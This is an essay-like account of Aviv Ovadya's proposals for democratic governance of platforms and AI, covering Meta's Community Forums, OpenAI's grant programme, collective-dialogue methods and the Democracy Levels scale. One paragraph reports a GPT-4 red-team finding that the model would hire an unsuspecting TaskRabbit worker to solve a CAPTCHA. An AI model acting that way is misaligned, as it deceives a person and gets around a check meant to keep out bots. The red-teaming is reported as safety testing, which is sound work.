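After the climate pilot, Meta told the Behavioural Insights Team that it had used the lessons in several efforts to educate users. These included a tool for attaching trusted climate information to a comment and further support for Facebook's Climate Science Center. Both fit the participants' preference for information over suppression. But the team described them as part of "ongoing efforts", so it is unclear what the assemblies changed.

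The forums had no visible influence on Meta's later decisions about speech. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would abandon its fact-checking programme and loosen its speech rules, as Axios reported in *AI's new no-rules world* (2025). That July the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025) found that Meta no longer referred to climate disinformation specifically and covered it only under general misinformation rules. Meta's list of forums includes none on either change. Ovadya had designed platform assemblies for divisive policies like these, and Meta had been running forums for nearly three years when Zuckerberg made the January announcement.

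The most specific result that Meta reports is from the metaverse forum, which it credits with "a direct role" in adding mute assist to the tools it offers creators of public virtual worlds. Mute assist automatically detects speech in those worlds. The forum considered public spaces but concentrated on members-only ones. On its separate page about the forum, Meta calls it a proof of concept and does not report what became of any of the 56 proposals.

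Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum influenced notices about AI activity, what chatbots remember and a more neutral default for AI agents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Meta would have made the same choices anyway. A company that wanted to build personalised chatbots had good reason to welcome advice that they should remember past conversations.

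The programme continued in 2026, mainly through reports on the previous year's forums. The industry-wide forum of November 2025 brought in Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Its participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless there were safeguards such as a right of final approval. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, associate director Alice Siu promised another industry-wide forum, with more companies, later in 2026. Meta's June list did not yet include a forum for that year.

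Meta published its findings on wearables that same month. American participants preferred to leave the use of these devices to individuals, while Indian participants leaned slightly towards government rules in public places. The only effect that Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* mentions is that product teams "receive briefings". This seems at odds with Meta's March 2026 page *Governance Innovation*, which describes the forums as placing "more control in the hands of users".

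Ovadya wanted only about 100 seats, so the fall in numbers since 2022 is not a serious problem in itself. The change of subject matters more, because Meta first asked what it should do about misleading posts, and by 2025 it was asking what people wanted from AI agents and smart glasses. Those are reasonable questions, but the answers are closer to market research than to a public decision about Facebook's rules.

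### Reception and a rival design

Newton was Ovadya's most prominent supporter in the press. In Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy* (2022), he argued that ordinary users should have a direct voice in policy, and that public distrust was already doing platforms serious harm. Equality by Lot, a blog for advocates of sortition, pointed its readers to Ovadya's paper, and Ovadya discussed the paper on Techdirt's podcast episode *What Is Platform Democracy?*

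Newton was more suspicious of the expert councils that Spotify, TikTok and Twitter had set up. He thought companies intended them partly to stave off regulation and public-relations crises. Gowder similarly described Facebook's old user votes as perhaps "sham legitimation". The forums could be seen the same way, since Meta gets credit for consulting the public but keeps every decision for itself. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that it was fair to ask whether a company would use the results, but insisted that "the commitment is very real".

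It would be better for Meta to commit in advance, as Ovadya proposed. Governments also ignore assemblies, but voters can punish them for it, whereas Facebook's users cannot vote Zuckerberg out. Meta has accepted limits on its power before. It funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust and has pledged to follow its rulings on individual posts, but it has given the forums no comparable authority. Ovadya and colleagues later devised the Democracy Levels, a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over.

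Control of the agenda is a harder problem. Canning Malkin, who reviewed projects at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic with Nardine Alnemr in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024), told Democracy Technologies that governments limit what an assembly can achieve before anyone selects its members. Companies can do the same. Ovadya's advertising example has this weakness because Zuckerberg chooses the question. Letting an independent body choose it would help, provided the company could not veto inconvenient subjects.

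Gowder agreed with Ovadya that handing sensitive decisions to the public could protect platforms from political pressure, but he wanted permanent institutions. He proposed three layers of councils covering the whole social media industry. Lotteries among users and non-users would fill the local councils. Each might have up to fifty members, who would serve six-month terms and could renew them once. Local councils would choose most members of the regional councils, which would choose a global council. Local councils would also hear appeals against moderation decisions and could propose changes to the rules, and companies would have to give reasoned replies. Regional councils could block a company's new rule if about 80 percent of them objected.

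This design addresses two problems that a single assembly leaves open. Gowder doubted that anyone could fairly decide in advance which populations to represent, so his global council would hear requests from excluded groups that wanted their own councils. He also warned that ordinary people can be prejudiced. A fair lottery in India, for instance, would select some Hindu nationalists. He hoped that councils with overlapping powers would restrain one another. In Ovadya's 100-seat assembly, a minority making up 5 percent of the population would have about five seats, too few to block a proposal that reaches 70 percent support.

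Gowder estimated that his councils would involve a few thousand people and cost very little compared with the billions that platforms spend on moderation. The greater obstacle is political: he ideally wanted an international treaty to provide the legal framework and the largest companies to join together, but he expected them to resist any deeper loss of control. A single willing chief executive could start Ovadya's assembly, but the same executive could decline to hold another.

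## Democratic processes for governing AI

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Ovadya served on its red team, which attacked the model to find weak points. The team found, among other things, that the model would hire an unsuspecting worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* (2023) that OpenAI was able to fix such problems before release. Ovadya argued in WIRED that this was not enough, because a model can behave as its maker wants and still disrupt schools, newsrooms or armies that are not ready for it.

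He called his remedy "violet teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. A violet team would use the unreleased model to defend the institutions it might harm. Ovadya suggested a "resilience incubator" that would pair people who know those institutions with developers who can quickly build protective products. He gave the example of tools that scan text for signs of fraud or manipulation in an interview with Marketplace's Meghan McCarty Carino, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023).

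Such tools might weaken the laser phishing he had predicted in 2018. But violet teaming leaves the company to judge when the defences are ready, and Newton thought it could be only part of the regulation that AI needed. Ovadya told McCarty Carino that neither giving everyone the technology nor relying on companies to be responsible was enough. He wanted a representative sample of the people AI would affect, nearly everyone alive in his view, to set the limits.

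### OpenAI's grants and the case for AI democracy

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Ovadya advised the programme. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its code. OpenAI suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. It did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", and said the answers mattered less than finding better processes.

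OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the program drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and that many teams saw public opinion change frequently, even from one day to the next. A rule set by a process that meets only once could therefore soon stop reflecting public opinion. Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more enthusiastic about the models' behavior. OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

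Ovadya made the wider case that October in his Journal of Democracy essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023). He saw two dangerous paths. In "autocratic centralization", a few companies or authoritarian states control extraordinarily powerful systems. In "ungovernable decentralization", everybody has such systems, without guardrails, and some people use them to do irreversible harm. He wanted a democratic mixture of central control and wide access, and thought four developments could make it possible:

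- Representative deliberations, which governments had already used hundreds of times. Ovadya wanted the wider public to follow the members' progress through the mass media and send in opinions, a practice he called "parascaling".
- AI augmentation, in which software translates, summarises evidence, takes over some of the work of facilitators and suggests statements on which a group might agree.
- Democracy-as-a-service, in which independent organisations run deliberations for governments or companies, much as other firms supply voting machines. Their experience carries over from one client to the next, and the client stays at arm's length.
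- Platform democracy, which he now extended to "AI democracy". Ovadya disclosed that he had worked with Twitter on a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022.

In February 2023, Equality by Lot contrasted Ovadya's proposal that lottery-selected bodies govern AI with the political theorist Hélène Landemore's proposal that AI manage such bodies' deliberations. By October, Ovadya was arguing for both.

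Ovadya had two uses in mind for democratic processes. One was alignment, which means making an AI system follow a chosen set of principles. A company or group of companies might convene a deliberation every quarter to revise those principles. The other was global agreement on the most dangerous systems. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can take it back, and others may be able to remove its safeguards. A single developer's decision can therefore affect people in every country, most of whom have no say in the laws that govern that developer.

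This is a good argument for a global process, but Ovadya had no convincing way to bring in authoritarian states. He thought China might take part if it kept control over how the proceedings were broadcast at home. Yet by his own account, legitimacy depends partly on the public being able to watch people like themselves learn and change their minds.

### Collective dialogues

One of OpenAI's ten grants went to a team that Ovadya advised on the design and running of its process. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe how they wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Andrew Konya worked at Remesh, whose online platform hosted the discussions. For medical advice, the method went like this:

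1. About 250 people, recruited to resemble the American public, read about the issue, answered open questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software predicted the missing votes.
2. The software ranked the answers by how well they did across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned the best ones into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which to keep.
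3. Doctors and other experts suggested corrections.
4. A second group of about 250 reviewed the draft and gave reasons for and against it. The organisers revised it again.
5. A third group of 1,000 read the final version and voted on each clause and on the whole.

The ranking in the second step uses Remesh's bridging rule, which scores an answer by its lowest approval rate in any group. The groups reflect characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and party. GPT-4 also estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly an answer supports the clause drawn from it, and the software multiplies the two numbers. One clause telling assistants to link to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 for support and 0.6 for bridging, giving a final score of 0.48. The organisers usually picked 7 to 15 clauses from a ranked list of 30 to 40.

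Experts significantly changed the text. An early draft told assistants to use "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors ranked the sources, from medical societies' guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and 64 percent of the final voters supported the resulting clause.

Overall support was 75 percent for the medical policy, 78 percent for the vaccine policy and 81 percent for the policy on wars and conflicts. Support for each policy was at least 70 percent in every demographic group, and 87 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported the vaccine policy. Each run took about two weeks. Recruiting the participants cost between $9,500 and $12,000, whereas a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But the itemised costs exclude the organisers' time and the cost of building the software.

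The high support for the finished policy is unsurprising because the method selects ideas that every group already likes. For example, 94 percent supported a vaccine clause saying that the AI should always suggest consulting a medical professional. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions that require a decision but lack consensus. About two-thirds of the participants also saw only the final draft, and participants never spoke directly to one another.

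OpenAI reported that every session in this project included a few people who thought an assistant's answers should never be restricted. Bridging does not protect such a minority if its members are scattered across all the groups. The organisers also had considerable power because they chose the briefing material, the clauses and the experts, whom they found through personal contacts.

Other tools that use AI to find agreement have similar limits. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes written opinions from a group and drafts statements that all the members might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings to choose one. The members' criticisms then guide the next draft. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues note that the tool does not teach participants about the subject or let them talk to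 each other. Participants might also pull the result in their direction by feigning extreme opinions, and outsiders cannot easily audit the models. The tool could be useful as part of an assembly but would be a poor replacement for one.

### The Democracy Levels

Nothing obliged OpenAI to adopt a single clause of the policies that Konya and colleagues produced. The assessment of the Habermas Machine belongs to a larger effort to distinguish consultations like this from real transfers of power. Ovadya and colleagues call their scale the Democracy Levels, and modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It starts from a unilateral authority, meaning a company, government or other body that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval. Their running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people:

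| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules itself |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The public produces finished rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
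| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The rules apply unless a procedure set in advance finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met, such as the planned deployment of a new model |
| L5 | Governs the system itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, and check one another |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let the public set rules on persuasion that the company cannot veto (L3), while making every decision about releases alone. It can also put a time limit on a commitment, for example by making the rules binding for two years.

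A higher level is not always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask three further sets of questions:

- Process quality: are the participants representative and well informed? Do they deliberate, and produce something specific enough to use? Can the process withstand manipulation, and can outsiders understand it?
- Delegation: has the authority fitted the process into its own operations, committed itself to the result, and found a legal or technical way to bind itself?
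- Trust: does the public know about the process, want to take part and accept the outcome? Can watchdogs hold the authority to its promises?

Meta's Oversight Board shows why the scheme needs both parts. Ovadya and colleagues put the board's rulings on individual posts at L4, because it regularly makes binding decisions without needing Meta's agreement to each one, but they put its policy recommendations at only L1. The board wasn't designed to represent the public, so the L4 rating reflects how much power Meta has given away, not how democratically the board uses it. By contrast, Meta intends its Community Forums to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, which puts them at L1.

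Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, is also at L1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles in training a released model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the experiment could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to adopt the result could have made it L3, and neither change would have required a different role for the public.

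OpenAI has since asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared their answers with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour the company intends. The respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. This had a more direct effect on a leading company's rules than Anthropic's single clause, but it is still L1 on the scale, because a survey supplies opinions and leaves the company to draft the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls such work a form of "public feedback".

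Binding commitments were still a goal in 2026. In *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?* (2026), Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation writes that it aims "over time" to help AI laboratories make "irrevocable governance commitments" under which high-stakes decisions would trigger public participation. If the results of that participation were binding, the process would be L4.

### The AI & Democracy Foundation

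The AI & Democracy Foundation is a Californian charity with a board of four, including Ovadya. Several of his co-authors work there, among them Konya, Thorburn and Kyle Redman. It divides its work into strategy (finding gaps in democratic systems), capacity-building (developing what would fill them) and adoption (persuading institutions to use the results). Its About page lists its board and staff but not its funders.

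It mostly advises others rather than running deliberations itself. Its *Frequently asked questions* mentions support for pilots at Meta and OpenAI. Besides the Democracy Levels, it maintains a map of the tools and research that deliberation still lacks, which *For funders* presents as a guide to where money would do the most good. It and DemocracyNext, another organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, coordinate a network of people who build and study technology for deliberation.

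These roles conflict. The foundation wants AI companies as partners, advises the people who fund its field, and publishes the scale by which outsiders might judge the companies. Two people who worked for Meta co-wrote the Democracy Levels paper, which rates Meta's forums. The forums' low rating suggests that this did not soften the judgement, but a watchdog with no ties to the companies would be better placed to apply the scale.

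The foundation's warning is broader than Ovadya's in 2018. The foundation predicts that without rapid action AI will bring a "degradation of democracy, human agency, and liberty" and "immense power concentration". Ovadya had feared that citizens would no longer know enough to hold their leaders to account. The foundation also fears that the people who control AI may become too powerful for even well-informed citizens to restrain. Better information would not solve that problem, so the foundation concentrates on who makes the decisions.

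### Objections and replies

Ovadya and colleagues largely agree with people who would let users choose how AI behaves. They reserve democratic processes for decisions that affect third parties, that people cannot easily escape and that matter enough to justify the expense. One example they give is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. A company that releases a dangerous model could harm people who never use it. Ovadya and colleagues also argue that switching between AI systems is often difficult, so users have less choice than they seem to.

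A related objection is that ordinary people should not decide technical questions. The foundation replies that participants should mainly settle questions of value, such as who should bear a risk, after hearing from experts. It admits that technical questions and questions of value cannot be completely separated. For the medical guidelines, for example, doctors ranked the sources, but how much an assistant should tell a worried patient depends partly on values.

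The case for leaving AI to governments is stronger. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. Ovadya and colleagues want regulation too, but say it comes slowly, stops at national borders and may serve politicians who want to entrench themselves. Companies could test new processes sooner, and governments could adopt them later.

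A company could use a consultation to keep regulators away, and the way Ovadya and colleagues pitch their idea to companies adds to that danger. They argue that democratic processes cost substantially less than complying with regulation after the fact or reorganising under antitrust law. Their questionnaire for helping organisations choose a level also includes the chance of "preferential regulatory outcomes" as a reason to act early. Such arguments may be necessary to interest chief executives, but they are also a good reason for legislators to ignore anything at L1 when deciding whether a company needs regulating.

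Ovadya and colleagues argue, against the view that a company should serve only its shareholders, that profit benefits society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually requires effective government. They also think public trust will become more valuable to shareholders as AI grows more important. This second argument is weaker when the public wants something expensive. An executive who expects an assembly to delay a profitable model has a financial reason not to convene it, and L1 does not require him to.

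Others worry that democracy would slow AI down and help authoritarian rivals. Ovadya and colleagues answer that better tools can make deliberation faster, and that democracies would be defending their values by deliberating. The two-week runs by Konya and colleagues support the claim about speed, although they were much less thorough than an assembly. An emergency may not leave even two weeks, and the questionnaire lists emergencies as a reason to aim lower. Some delay may also be right if an informed public decides that a model is not safe enough to release.

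Outside critics have attacked the existing experiments more than the theory. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post from the Odyssean Institute on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens OpenAI's grants to market research because the company kept all the power and the grants didn't affect its release decisions. It also faults Anthropic's experiment for giving people too little context. Participants produced principles such as "AI should be more convenient", which is hard to train a model on. The institute wants enforceable institutions and planned to run a fuller process of its own in 2026.

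Ovadya would accept much of this, since his scale puts both companies one step above no public involvement. The disagreement is about whether that step will lead to further ones. In *Democracy as Approximation* (2024) he argued that every real democracy is an imperfect version of an unattainable ideal, and he and his colleagues prefer to measure progress against current practice. That comparison is reasonable for a first pilot, but it becomes a weaker defence each time a company repeats the exercise without giving up any control.

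The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the goal of democratizing AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which the Odyssean Institute quotes, he calls wider participation resource-intensive and "morally myopic", and recommends making administrative and executive bodies more democratic instead. This is partly compatible with Ovadya's work, because a regulator could also convene an assembly and bind itself to the result. But Himmelreich would focus on public institutions that already have legal authority over companies, whereas an AI company has to be persuaded to give up its authority.
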